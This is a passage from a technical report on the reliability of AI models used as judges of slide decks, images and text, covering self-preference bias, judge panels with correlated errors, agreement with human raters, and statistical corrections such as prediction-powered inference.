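| 100 | Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Tripling the runs reduces the error in one system's average by 5%, while tripling the briefs reduces it by 42%. If judging is the only cost, one run per document is always best.

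If making a document costs *c* times as much as judging it once, the best number of judging runs per document is about (*R*/*D*)√*c*. With *c* = 25, that gives two runs for estimating one system's average and about five for estimating the gap between two systems.

Averaging a system's scores across many videos reduces the noise in them. *WorldJen* (2026) graded 300 generated videos from six systems twice. Individual scores from the two runs had a correlation of only 0.756, but each system's average changed by at most 0.053 on a five-point scale.

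Too few documents can leave a ranking uncertain even when the judge is stable. Wang, Chi and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from their results without rerunning the judge. The system that led the full benchmark came first in 60.0% of the draws with 50 tasks, 74.8% with 100 and 97.4% with 500.

Repeated runs matter more when someone has to choose between two particular decks. With *R* = 3.3, noise gives the gap between two single scores a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and averaging three runs per deck reduces this to 2.7. When Fan and colleagues compared single-run scores, the higher-scoring deck was the one people preferred only 46.7% of the time when the gap was under two points, but 87.0% of the time when it was ten or more. A grader could therefore start with one run per deck and repeat only the close cases, using both orders if the judge sees the two decks in the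 same prompt.

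## Does a second judge correct the first one's bias?

Running the same judge again can't correct an error it makes every time. A different model may not share that error, so a second judge can help with biases specific to one model, such as self-preference. It helps much less with mistakes that most models make. Most of the evidence comes from image captions, generated images and text, but one study used slides.

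### Why self-preference is hard to measure

A judge may give its own decks the highest score because they are the best. In the AeSlides study, GPT-5.2 ranked its own slides first, and only the human ratings showed that they weren't the best.

Without human ratings, researchers can compare the scores a judge gives its own work with the scores other judges give that work. Suppose judge X scores decks 4.0 on average but scores its own decks 4.5. If the other judges also rate X's decks half a point above their own averages, the higher score probably reflects the decks' quality. If they rate X's decks only 0.1 above their averages, the remaining 0.4 looks like self-preference.

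Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, developed a method of this kind called Philautia-Eval, after the Greek word for self-love. It works as follows:

1. Twelve VLMs each write a one-sentence caption for 4,500 photographs.
2. The same twelve models score all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without. This gives 1,296,000 scores.
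3. A program puts the average scores in a table with one row per caption writer and one column per judge.
4. It standardises each column by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes differences in how generous the judges are.
5. It then standardises each row in the same way, which removes differences in how good the captions are, according to the twelve judges together.

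A model's *philautia score* is the result when it judges itself. A positive score means that the model rates its own captions higher than the judges do on average. The last column below shows how an ensemble of five judges, described later, rated the same models' captions.

| Model | Judging itself, with human captions | Judging itself, without them | Ensemble judging it, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
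| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 | 0.67 |

All twelve models had positive self-preference scores in both conditions. If the models had no self-preference, we would expect about half of the scores to be negative. Giving the judges human captions didn't reliably reduce self-preference, since it lowered some models' scores and raised others'.

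In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's caption described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph. Most judges scored this caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it full marks.

One possible cause is that a model tends to write text to which it assigns a high probability, and earlier research found that text judges overrate such text. Koyama and colleagues suggest that VLMs inherit this bias, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation.

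### What a philautia score leaves out

A philautia score doesn't measure how many points a judge adds to its own work. With twelve judges, the score can't exceed √11, or about 3.3, and a model reaches that limit whenever the other eleven agree exactly and it rates itself even slightly higher. InternVL2.5-8B's score of 3.03 therefore shows that it was almost alone in rating its captions so highly, but the effect on a benchmark could be large or small.

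The method also treats the judges' shared opinion as the measure of quality. If most of them overrate long captions, a judge that correctly prefers its own short ones will seem biased. Human ratings of the same captions would help distinguish unusual taste from bias.

Judges can also favour related models. Four of the twelve models were based on Qwen, and nine of the twelve scores they gave each other were positive. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four had a higher result. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two later LLaVA models, which inherited parts of its training process. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other although they come from different companies, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee neutrality.

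### What an ensemble changes

Koyama and colleagues then combined several judges into a weighted average called Pomms. They chose the weights to fit human ratings of about 26,000 captions. The table shows the results as they added judges one at a time. The last two columns show agreement with people on two sets of captions, as Kendall's tau multiplied by 100.

| Judges | Philautia score | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert |
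|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| Adding Eagle2-9B | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| Adding LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −0.19 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| Adding DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |

The second judge didn't help here. InternVL2.5-8B had the strongest self-preference, and the pair's score was higher than GPT-4o's alone, although the two scores were calculated slightly differently. Adding a third judge brought a clear improvement.

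Koyama and colleagues prefer the five-judge version because its score is closest to zero. The three-judge version seems better for most purposes, since it agreed more with people on both sets and still had much less self-preference than GPT-4o. The five-judge version also underrated the captions of one of its members, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with a score of −0.90.

Averaging scores across judges mainly dilutes self-preference. Suppose a benchmark compares decks from models A, B, C and D, and the judges are A, B and C. If each judge adds 0.6 points to its own decks, A, B and C each gain 0.2 points in the average. Comparisons among those three are fair, but each has a 0.2-point advantage over D. A judge unrelated to any of the four models would avoid this.

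### How much a panel is worth

An early case for panels came from Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). According to Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), they found that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. The argument is that different models make different mistakes, so the majority can outvote a model that is wrong. In the PRIMEAPE tests, for example, Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards the first answer and GPT-5 towards the second, so including both in a panel would cancel some of the bias.

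The benefit shrinks when judges make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, where an error counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. If each judge's errors have variance σ², the variance of the average over *n* judges is

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

For *m* independent judges it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

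*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

| Error correlation ρ | 3 judges are worth | 9 judges are worth | Unlimited judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | Unlimited |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If three judges each judge 80% of deck pairs correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 90% of the time. If they instead always give the same verdict on a random 60% of the pairs and their errors are independent on the rest, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.6 and the majority is right only 84% of the time.

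Unanimous verdicts lose even more of their value. With independent errors, 1.5% of them would be wrong. In the second case, 15% would be.

The formula describes how much the panel's error varies, not how accurate the panel is. A panel equivalent to 1.4 judges may still be less accurate than its best member if the others are poor.

### Measured correlations between judges

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge classified the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct.

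The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. With independent judges who had the same individual error rates, the vote would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

On three other sets of text, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Kohli compared a panel with its own best member, while Verga and colleagues compared small models with a large one, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Finding the best member requires labelled examples. Without them, a panel can protect against choosing a poor judge.

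Using judges from different companies helped little. The correlation between judges was only 0.047 higher within a model family than between families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between two judges from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. More elaborate voting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, except for one method that improved results on one dataset and worsened them on another.

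Newer and stronger judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of text answers with known preferences. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test of judges, each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

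Some pairs are hard, which could make any set of judges fail together. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which they measured by how well a group of small open judges had done. The average correlation between the closed judges on RewardBench barely changed.

The average correlation between closed and open judges was much lower, at 0.07. The next table compares three panels. PKU-SafeRLHF contains pairs of answers labelled for human preference.

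| Panel | Worth on RewardBench | Average judge, RewardBench | Majority, RewardBench | Average judge, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% | 71% | 68.0% |
| Five small open judges | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% | 65% | 69.0% |
| Six closed and five open judges | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% | 67% | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, the mixed panel had the most independent evidence, but three strong judges beat it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the closed judges were less accurate, the mixed panel came first. Both gaps are small, about seven pairs out of 400 on RewardBench and ten out of 300 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Weak judges therefore seem most useful when they are nearly as accurate as the strong ones and fail on different items.

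Panels can also help more than Kohli's results suggest. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still outperformed each of its members. Here, adding a new model family helped more than adding another prompt for an existing one.

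### Counting decks instead of votes

Shared errors can also make a small difference between two systems look statistically significant. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of decks, they produce 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs. A test that treats those votes as 1,000 independent observations will understate the uncertainty.

Hossain and colleagues measured the effect by drawing thousands of random sets of 100 text pairs. In one category, the difference was significant in 79% of the sets when the test counted votes and in 52% when it counted pairs. The two methods led to different conclusions in 28% of the sets. In two other categories, they did so in at most 2%, because the result was clear either way.

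The correlations above come from text, so anyone using a panel for slides needs to measure them again. One way is to add known faults to good slides. Suppose two judges each miss 20 of 100 such faults. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about four. If they both miss 12, the correlation is

ρ = (0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20)/(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5.

Close agreement between models, as in VLM-SlideEval's results on damaged layouts, can't replace this test. Kohli's estimates became stable with about 200 labelled items, so the test doesn't need a large benchmark.

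### What open judges add

Open models have different strengths from closed ones, and the same open model can look strong on one test and weak on another. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators that combine several reference pictures and follow visual instructions, such as a layout of boxes or an arrow showing the light's direction. Three judges scored the results on six criteria, including text instructions and visual quality.

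On 168 images, the open judge Qwen3-VL-32B had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with human scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.74, GPT-5 reached 0.78, and the correlation between human raters was 0.80. Qwen3-VL also ranked the eight generators in the same order as the closed judges' average, except for two that were nearly tied.

It missed an important difference on one criterion, though. The scores below show how well four generators followed the visual instructions.

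| Generator | Average of GPT-5 and Gemini | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 5.67 | 7.74 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 5.23 | 7.76 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 4.57 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 4.35 | 7.40 |

GPT-5 and Gemini both rated Google's generators higher for following the instructions. Self-preference can't explain GPT-5's ratings, because it rated a competitor's images higher. Qwen3-VL gave all four generators similar scores, with GPT-Image-1.5 scoring highest.

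As in the human check of PPTEval, a wide spread in quality probably raised the overall correlation and hid this weakness. In the closed judges' ratings, the four generators mentioned above averaged 7.0 to 7.6 across the six criteria, while the four open generators averaged 3.9 to 4.9.

*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also used generated images, but set a harder test by comparing answers to individual checklist items. Five people answered 5,924 yes/no questions about 800 images without knowing which system had made them, and their majority answer was the standard.

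| Judge | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.3% | 0.642 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 0.618 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 84.9% | 0.617 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 80.0% | 0.472 |

Qwen3-VL was about five percentage points behind on raw agreement but much further behind on kappa, which discounts the roughly 60% agreement expected by chance. Three closed judges from different companies agreed with people to almost the same extent, but this doesn't show whether they made the same mistakes.

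Gemini 3 Pro, which also wrote the checklist questions, was the only judge for the main MDMR-Bench ranking. It put OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 first with 88.8%, ahead of Google's Nano Banana Pro with 85.1%. Because Gemini is also a Google model, this result is more convincing than if Nano Banana Pro had come first.

### Small open judges

Smaller open models are cheaper to run, but some can't judge at all. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of them, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, in a study whose title also begins *Judging the Judges*. The models compared pairs of answers or captions about charts. The reference verdicts came from GPT-4o and the larger open judge LLaVA-Critic-70B, so the results mainly show how closely small models match the verdicts of larger ones.

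The best judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, agreed with the reference verdicts on 77% to 80% of pairs. PaliGemma-3B and ChartGemma-3B scored 0% because they never returned an answer in the required format. ChartGemma's training on charts didn't help, since understanding charts is a different skill from following instructions for judging.

Even the best small judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, had serious weaknesses. Its bias towards long answers was the strongest among the models tested for that bias. In another test, judges had to choose between an answer that followed detailed instructions and one that ignored them. LLaVA-Critic-7B chose correctly only 45.5% of the time, slightly below chance, while mPLUG-Owl3-7B reached 93.5%. A small judge should therefore be tested on the exact task it will do.

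Two of the paper's authors also rated 100 answers from 1 to 5. Their scores differed from LLaVA-Critic-70B's by an average of 0.81 points and from GPT-4o's by 0.93. These are large differences on a five-point scale, so even the reference verdicts only roughly matched human opinion.

### Why fixed weights matter

Whatever their accuracy, open judges have the advantage that anyone can keep the exact version and repeat the grading years later. A closed service may offer fixed versions, such as the ones VIF-Bench uses, but its developer can still withdraw them. Oshima and colleagues added Qwen3-VL partly for this reason.

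Suppose a benchmark grades one slide system in January and another in December. If the closed judge has changed by then, a higher score for the second system may be due to the new judge. The researchers can regrade the January decks, but if the old judge is gone, they can't check the original scores. An open judge with fixed weights can grade both sets in the same way.

To reproduce a judge's score, other researchers need the prompt, the rendered images, the image size and the software settings as well as the fixed weights. A reproducible score can still be biased, so it needs to be checked against human judgments.

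Oshima and colleagues spent about $47 to grade 1,241 images from one generator with both closed judges. An open judge has no fee per request, but it requires a computer that can run it.

### A two-judge check on slides

In *SLIDEFORGE*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a second judge on slides. Their system, of the same name, changes a deck's visual style while trying to keep its content and make the deck easy to edit. They used it to restyle academic conference decks, and a VLM scored the results from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including readability and whether the information was preserved.

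SLIDEFORGE runs largely on Claude models, making about 44 calls to Claude Opus and 25 to Claude Sonnet to restyle a six-slide deck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the main judge of the restyled decks, so self-preference could have raised SLIDEFORGE's scores. The researchers therefore repeated the grading with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| System | Claude's overall score | Gemini's overall score |
|---|---|---|
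| SLIDEFORGE | 6.20 | 6.63 |
| AutoPresent | 5.33 | 4.57 |
| GPT-Image-2 with Claude | 4.71 | 4.09 |

Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but the size of SLIDEFORGE's lead over AutoPresent is much less certain than its direction. The lead was 0.87 points with Claude as judge and 2.06 with Gemini, so Claude's self-preference is unlikely to explain it.

The shared ranking can't rule out a preference that both judges have. Both saw the same images and used the same six criteria, which the researchers had chosen. If both miss small faults or overvalue a certain style, they can agree on a wrong ranking. With only three systems, two judges ranking at random would give the same order one time in six.

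Human ratings provide stronger support. Eight people scored 30 of the restyled decks and also gave SLIDEFORGE the highest average. The VLM judge and the human raters agreed less closely on individual results. Their Spearman correlation was 0.48, and they picked the same winner 73.3% of the time.

### Averaging scores or reporting each ranking

The two SLIDEFORGE judges disagreed about one quality: whether the whole deck had a consistent visual identity.

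| System | Claude | Gemini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDEFORGE | 6.88 | 8.51 | 7.70 |
| AutoPresent | 7.06 | 7.94 | 7.50 |
| GPT-Image-2 with Claude | 6.63 | 8.16 | 7.40 |

Claude ranked AutoPresent first and Gemini ranked it last. Averaging their scores puts SLIDEFORGE first and hides this disagreement. It also gives more influence to the judge whose scores are further apart. Gemini scored SLIDEFORGE 0.57 points above AutoPresent, which outweighed Claude's 0.18-point gap in favor of AutoPresent.

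Averaging the judges' scores is useful when a system needs one number, for example to choose among drafts or as a training reward. Standardising each judge's scores first prevents the judge with the widest range from dominating the average. Averaging ranks also prevents this, but it discards how far apart the scores were.

For a claim that one system is better than another, separate rankings from each judge are more informative than an average, because readers can see whether the result depends on a judge related to one of the systems. VIF-Bench's main results give only the average of GPT-5's and Gemini's scores. Its appendix reports Qwen3-VL's scores separately, and only the appendix shows the missed difference between the Google and OpenAI generators. When judges disagree about the winner, the decks that led to the disagreement are good candidates for limited human grading time.

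## What agreement with human raters shows

Supporters of overall scores, checklists and trained judges all cite agreement with human raters as evidence that their method works. The strength of that evidence depends on which documents the raters compared, how closely they looked, and how often they agreed with each other.

### Calibrating DeckQuiz

*ReDeck* presents a slide generator of the same name and a benchmark called DeckQuiz, which grades decks made from research papers. DeckQuiz has four parts, all judged by GPT-5.4. To check the judge, three people with slide-design experience each labelled ten items from every part. They used the same rubric as the judge, and none of them had helped write it.

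The researchers required a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.5 between the judge and the majority of the three people. Any part with a lower alpha would be left out of the main results.

| Part | What people labelled | Alpha between people | Alpha between judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContentQuiz | Correctness on questions about the paper | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| SpatialCheck | Number of layout faults of each kind | 0.81 | 0.74 |
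| Aesthetics | Five aspects of a slide's looks, from 0 to 5 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| DeckDesign | How well the deck organises information, from 0 to 3 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

All four parts passed. Agreement was highest for layout faults and lowest for looks, both between people and between the judge and people.

Ten items per part is a small sample, though. Suppose people mark five of ten yes/no items "yes". Alpha is then about 0.6 if the judge disagrees with them on two items and about 0.4 if it disagrees on three, so a single verdict can decide whether a part passes. Ten right-or-wrong labels also can't produce an alpha of exactly 0.68 (the nearest possible values are 0.63 and 0.75), so the calculation for ContentQuiz must differ in some way from the published description.

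The judge's figures are only 0.04 to 0.08 below the human ones, but the comparison favours the judge because it is compared with the majority of three people, which is more reliable than one person. Suppose each person is right about 80% of yes/no items and their errors are independent. Two people then agree on 68% of items, while a fourth, equally accurate person matches the majority of the other three on 74%. A judge as accurate as a person should therefore score above the human figure.

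### Choosing between whole decks

As with PPTEval's human check, labels based on the judge's own rubric can't show which decks people would choose. *ReDeck* tested people's preferences separately by having three annotators compare its decks with those of DeepPresenter, an earlier system, for 45 papers. The comparison hid the systems' names and randomised which deck was on the left.

The majority of raters preferred ReDeck's deck for 33 of the 45 papers, or 73% (95% confidence interval 59% to 84%). They considered it more faithful to the paper for 31, or 69% (54% to 80%). Both intervals lie above 50%, so this is good evidence that people prefer ReDeck to this rival. It is weaker evidence for the judge, because although DeckQuiz also put ReDeck ahead, choosing at random between two systems would match the raters' choice half the time.

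Vats and colleagues compared four systems in their study of SlideLab. Fifteen volunteers saw four anonymous decks for each of 30 papers, along with the paper, and picked the one they would present at a real conference. The volunteers knew the researchers, and some had written papers used in the test. SlideLab's decks received 96 of the 120 votes and won on 23 papers. Kimi Slides, a commercial product, won on the other seven.

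Pairs of volunteers agreed 79% of the time, but much of this came from SlideLab's popularity. If volunteers had voted at random, with an 80% chance of picking SlideLab and a 20% chance of picking Kimi Slides, they would have agreed 68% of the time. That would make the chance-corrected agreement only about 0.35.

The same problem affects the check on ConfArena, the judging method that simulates a conference talk. ConfArena picked the majority's favourite deck on 78.0% of papers and matched individual votes 70.5% of the time. A judge that always picked SlideLab would have scored 77% and 80% on the same two measures.

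### Agreeing on grades but not on answers

People can grade work similarly even when they would do the work differently. *Slides2MindMap* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that turn a course's lecture slides into a mind map, a branching diagram of its concepts. Two people and GPT-5.4 scored 48 of these maps from 1 to 5, using the same criteria. The table gives their agreement as quadratic weighted kappa.

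| Criterion | Between people | Between people and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Content accuracy | 0.862 | 0.811 |
| Structure | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| Usefulness for learning | 0.883 | 0.835 |
| Average | 0.845 | 0.807 |

On the same measure, GPT-5.2's agreement with human raters was only 0.19 in the AeSlides study of slide layout. Newer models and a different task may explain some of the difference, but a wide range of quality can also raise agreement, as in PPTEval's human check. In one of the mind-map comparisons, the methods' average scores ranged from 1.5 to 3.6.

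Wang and colleagues also had new annotators make maps for three courses without seeing the original expert maps. Compared with the originals, the new maps had an F1 of 0.62 for concepts and their levels in the hierarchy, and 0.55 for the connections between concepts. The paper's system scored 0.52 and 0.33. When a system is scored against one expert's answer, much of its shortfall may therefore come from differences that another expert would also have shown.

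### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional work from 44 occupations, including slide decks, reports and spreadsheets. Experts compared unlabeled work from models and a professional, taking over an hour per comparison on average.

They also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It receives the request, its reference files, two pieces of work and a rubric, and picks the better piece. For each comparison, its agreement with an expert is

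1 − |*H* − *A*|,

where *H* is the expert's verdict and *A* is the grader's. A verdict is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. The grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. These figures look less impressive beside a grader that calls every comparison a tie, which would score at least 50%.

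Experts agreed most with each other, and with the grader, on work from weak models, because that work is easier to tell from a professional's. The grader agreed with experts less on work from capable OpenAI models. That work is closer in quality to a professional's, which can explain part of the drop, since experts also disagree more with each other when quality is close. But the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on other companies' models, which suggests some self-preference.

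Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, for example when grading required internet access. OpenAI released the grader as an experimental service and said in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that it doesn't use the grader to replace experts. A later version of Patwardhan and colleagues' paper reports the same agreement figures and still recommends expert comparison. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has its own version of the benchmark, in which a panel of judge models compares the work in pairs (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

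Specific questions can produce much higher agreement. In *MKA* (2026), a judge and human experts checked professional work against pass/fail criteria. On GDPval's measure of agreement, the judge matched people 96.2% of the time and people matched each other 99.8% of the time, so the judge disagreed with people about 19 times as often as they disagreed with each other. When people are almost unanimous, a judge's disagreements are probably mistakes rather than differences of taste. In some cases, the judge rejected an answer that had the right meaning but different wording.

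Agreement also depends on how researchers collect human verdicts, because it is much easier for a judge to have its grades approved than to match grades people gave independently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human reviewers found 96% of a judge's grading acceptable or mainly acceptable. When people graded the work themselves, only 40% of the judge's scores were within ten percentage points of theirs, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders. The judge was also 6.4 points more lenient on average.

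### Single decks and system rankings

A judge can be poor at comparing single decks and still rank systems correctly. Suppose people prefer system A's deck to system B's on 70% of briefs. A judge agrees with people on 65% of the pairs, whichever deck they prefer, so it picks A on

0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 56%

of briefs. With 400 briefs, it would put A first about 99% of the time.

A judge can also agree with people on most pairs and still reverse their ranking of two systems if its errors mostly favour one of them. Suppose people prefer A on 53% of briefs, and a judge agrees with them on 90% of the pairs but all its errors favour B. It picks A on only 43% of briefs, so it will tend to rank B first however many briefs are used.

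In Vats and colleagues' study, ConfArena, PPTEval and SlidesGen-Bench all ranked SlideLab first and Kimi Slides second, as human raters did. PresentBench swapped the two. A random ranking of four systems would get the top two right one time in twelve, so each match is some evidence that the method can rank systems. A match is little help to a user who wants to know which of two decks is better.

### Easy pairs and close pairs

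Average agreement can hide poor performance on difficult pairs. If a test has equal numbers of easy and close pairs, a judge that agrees with people on 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the close ones has an overall agreement of 75%. A benchmark of the best current systems may consist almost entirely of close pairs, where this judge would do little better than chance. Fan and colleagues' results for rebuilt figures follow this pattern.

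Validation studies should therefore report agreement separately for close pairs, and include enough of them to measure it. They can also test whether the judge's errors affect the conclusion. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), which used text answers, reports 92.9% agreement between its automated grader and people on a random sample, and 88.3% on all the answers that people graded. The researchers then replaced automated grades with human ones and recalculated the results, which tests the conclusion more directly than an agreement figure does.

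### Quick impressions and checked facts

Human ratings can confirm a model's judgments only on what the raters checked. PresentBench's raters typically spent about three minutes on five decks, so agreement with them mostly shows that a model judges appearance and general impression as people do. This limit does not apply to agreement with GDPval's experts.

A judge can rank systems in the same order as people and still miss factual errors. PPTEval had matched the human ranking, but when Vats and colleagues planted a false number in each deck, PPTEval's content score fell only from 4.30 to 4.27. In the same test, PresentBench's pass rate on items that depend on the source paper rose from 27.5% to 45.0%. A false number can't have made the decks more accurate, so the rise probably comes from noise in the judge's verdicts.

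Matching people's favourite decks is therefore no assurance that a judge would notice the wrong collection day in the recycling deck.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Human labels can do more than show how often a judge is wrong. They can also correct its scores. For a yes/no item, *sensitivity* here is the share of items that truly pass and that the judge also passes. *Specificity* is the share of failing items that it fails. The judge's observed pass rate combines its correct passes with its mistaken ones:

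observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge overlooks more faults in system X's attractive decks than in system Y's plain ones:

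| System | True pass rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 66% |
| Y | 65% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 62% |

X appears to be four points better than Y, but Y is actually five points better than X. The formula recovers the true rates: (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.60 for X, and (0.62 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.65 for Y.

This works only if people label items from both systems separately. If a researcher pools the labels and uses a specificity of 0.8 for both, the corrected rates are 66% for X and 60% for Y, still in the wrong order. Using the same error rates for every system can widen the gaps between them but can't change their ranking if the judge is better than chance.

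*ReDeck*'s figures show how fragile the correction can be. In this case a defect counts as the positive result, so the judge's detection rate of 86% and false alarm rate of 8% give a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.92. The judge flagged 8.5% of the slides that ReDeck made with GPT-5.4. The formula gives a true defect rate of

(0.085 + 0.92 − 1)/(0.86 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.6%,

which would mean that nearly all the flagged slides were clean.

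But the specificity was estimated from only about 90 clean slides, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.96. A specificity of 0.96 gives a corrected defect rate of 5.5%, while 0.85 gives a negative rate, which is impossible. The judge's error rates on these slides may also differ from those in the validation sample. When a program checked the slides' code for the same kinds of defect, its share of clean slides per deck differed from the judge's by an average of only 1.4 percentage points. Either the judge raises fewer false alarms on these slides than the formula assumes, or the program and the judge raise many of the same false alarms.

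### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many cheap judge verdicts with a smaller number of human ones. The judge grades everything, and people grade a random sample. The average difference between the human and judge grades in the sample then corrects the judge's overall average:

estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human − judge) in the sample.

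If the judge passes 66% of all items, and people pass six percentage points fewer than the judge in the sample both rated, the estimated human pass rate for all items is 60%. This method also works for scores from 1 to 5 and doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

The method also gives an honest interval, because it includes the uncertainty in the correction. If the judge grades *N* items and people grade *n* of them, the standard error is approximately

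√[*V*/*N* + *W*/*n*],

where *V* is the variance of the judge's grades and *W* is the variance of the differences between human and judge grades. A judge with a constant bias is easy to correct, since the difference is the same on every item and *W* is zero. A judge whose errors vary from item to item is harder to correct.

For system X in the example above, with 1,000 judged items and 100 human labels, typical results would be:

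| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 66% | 63% to 69% |
| People alone | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Both combined | 60% | 51% to 69% |

The judge's interval is the narrowest, but it excludes the true rate of 60%. Combining the judge's labels with the human labels gives the right rate, but the interval is hardly narrower than with human labels alone because this judge makes too many errors. A more accurate judge would save more human work. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the combined interval would be about 55% to 65%, as narrow as one from about 320 human labels.

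Comparing systems takes more labels. With 100 labels per system, the estimated gap between X and Y would have an error of about 11 points either way, too large to establish Y's five-point lead. Getting the error down to five points would take about 420 human labels per system, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Using the same briefs for both systems could reduce that number.

The sample must be random, or the calculation must adjust for how the researchers chose it. If people label only the decks on which two judges disagree, the differences will be unusually large and the correction will be wrong without that adjustment. The method also treats the human labels as correct. If the raters don't check facts, the corrected score's interval will be valid only for their quick impressions.

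### What published intervals cover

An interval around a judge-based score often covers only some of the uncertainty. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, the three leading models have Elo ratings of 1866, 1857 and 1856, with intervals of about 26 points either way. A model with a ten-point Elo lead is expected to win about 51% of comparisons. Because the intervals overlap so much, the order of these three models is unsettled even if the panel of judges is unbiased. An interval calculated from the panel's verdicts alone can't account for a preference that all the judges share.

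Repeating the grading has the same limitation. Inspect Evals, an open collection of AI tests on a UK government site, describes a GDPval run in which OpenAI's grader assessed each submission three times. The 95% interval comes from *bootstrapping* over the grades (repeatedly drawing random sets of them and recalculating the score), so it captures only changes from run to run.

*MKA* bootstraps by resampling whole tasks rather than single criteria, which gives an interval of 94.7% to 97.6% for the judge's agreement with people. Criteria within one task often pass or fail together, so treating each as independent could make the interval too narrow. For slides, the equivalent is to resample whole decks or briefs rather than single checklist items.

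Readers also need to know how the researchers checked the judge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state:

- whether they compared the automated grader with people or with another grader;
- how many people took part and what qualifications they had;
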